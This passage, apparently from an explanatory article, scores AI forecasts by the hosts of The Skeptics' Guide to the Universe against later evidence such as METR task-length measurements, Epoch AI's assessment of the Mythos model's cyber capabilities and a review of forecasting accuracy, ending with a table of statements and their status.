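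Nine months later Steven was worried about AI being too capable. He discussed Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, in NeuroLogica Blog's *AI May Disrupt The Internet* (April 2026). Anthropic had given 40 software companies early access so they could fix their products before others had similar tools. Steven hoped this would turn out like the Y2K bug, a disaster that never happened because people prevented it.

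Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) partly supports Steven's alarm. It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit security flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

Steven had also become more concerned about who controls AI. Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of Defense because it wouldn't allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or to make final targeting decisions without a human involved. Steven thought Anthropic was trying to behave responsibly, but he didn't want society to depend on the goodwill of technology executives. He called for regulation, quality control and international standards that included China. He said AI was a different kind of threat from nuclear weapons but also needed international agreements "so that we don't accidentally destroy our civilization".

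His emphasis had changed considerably since the previous July, when his examples were bad art and customer service. He may not have changed his mind, because he still wanted careful testing before release and still worried about unreliable software. He had also started saying much the same thing about governments as Jay had in 2024. He doesn't give a date for AGI in either post, or say whether language models could lead to it.

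Bob's forecasts above date from May 2024, and he may have revised them on air since. A published summary of the 22 November 2025 episode of The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe describes AI as a financial bubble around technology that is "real and transformative". But the summary doesn't name a speaker, so it doesn't show what either brother thinks.

### How their expectations have held up

AI agents now do the kind of job on Steven's list, and much harder work too. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports a figure of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, mostly in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. That is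 nearly five doublings in twenty months, and METR thinks the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

Completing a task half the time is not good enough for an assistant with access to someone's email and credit card, so these figures don't establish how far anyone should trust one. But the continued pace of progress makes Jay's confidence look justified, though Bob was right that nobody could be sure of this in 2024.

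Most people who made numerical forecasts underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that AI experts had expected progress to be too slow, and that forecasters with strong general records did worse. Todd was more bullish than most, but he expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September. Bob's expectation of "a ride" looks good by comparison, but he gave no number that could be scored in the same way.

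| Statement | Speaker and date | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is "very close" to being an assistant for travel, calendars and email | Steven, May 2024 | Right, though he gave no deadline |
| AI is at the start of "a steeper and steeper curve" | Jay, May 2024 | Right so far, at least for software tasks |
| Progress might slow, as in an AI winter | Bob, May 2024 | Hasn't happened, but he only said it was possible |
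| The next five or ten years of AI will be "a ride" | Bob, May 2024 | Looks right, but too vague to score |
| Robots will do "extraordinary stuff" in five or ten years | Bob, May 2024 | Due between 2029 and 2034, and needs a definition of "extraordinary" |
| AI will mostly disrupt society in bad ways "if we are not careful" | Steven, July 2025 | Can't be scored without agreeing what counts as careful |
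| Anthropic is 12 to 18 months ahead of its rivals | Steven, citing Anthropic, April 2026 | Can be scored by comparing rival models, at the latest in October 2027 |

Of these statements, the closest to a forecast of AGI is Steven's 2009 estimate that computers would out-think people within a few decades of 2050. If progress continues at close to the rate METR currently measures, that estimate is more likely to be too late than too early.
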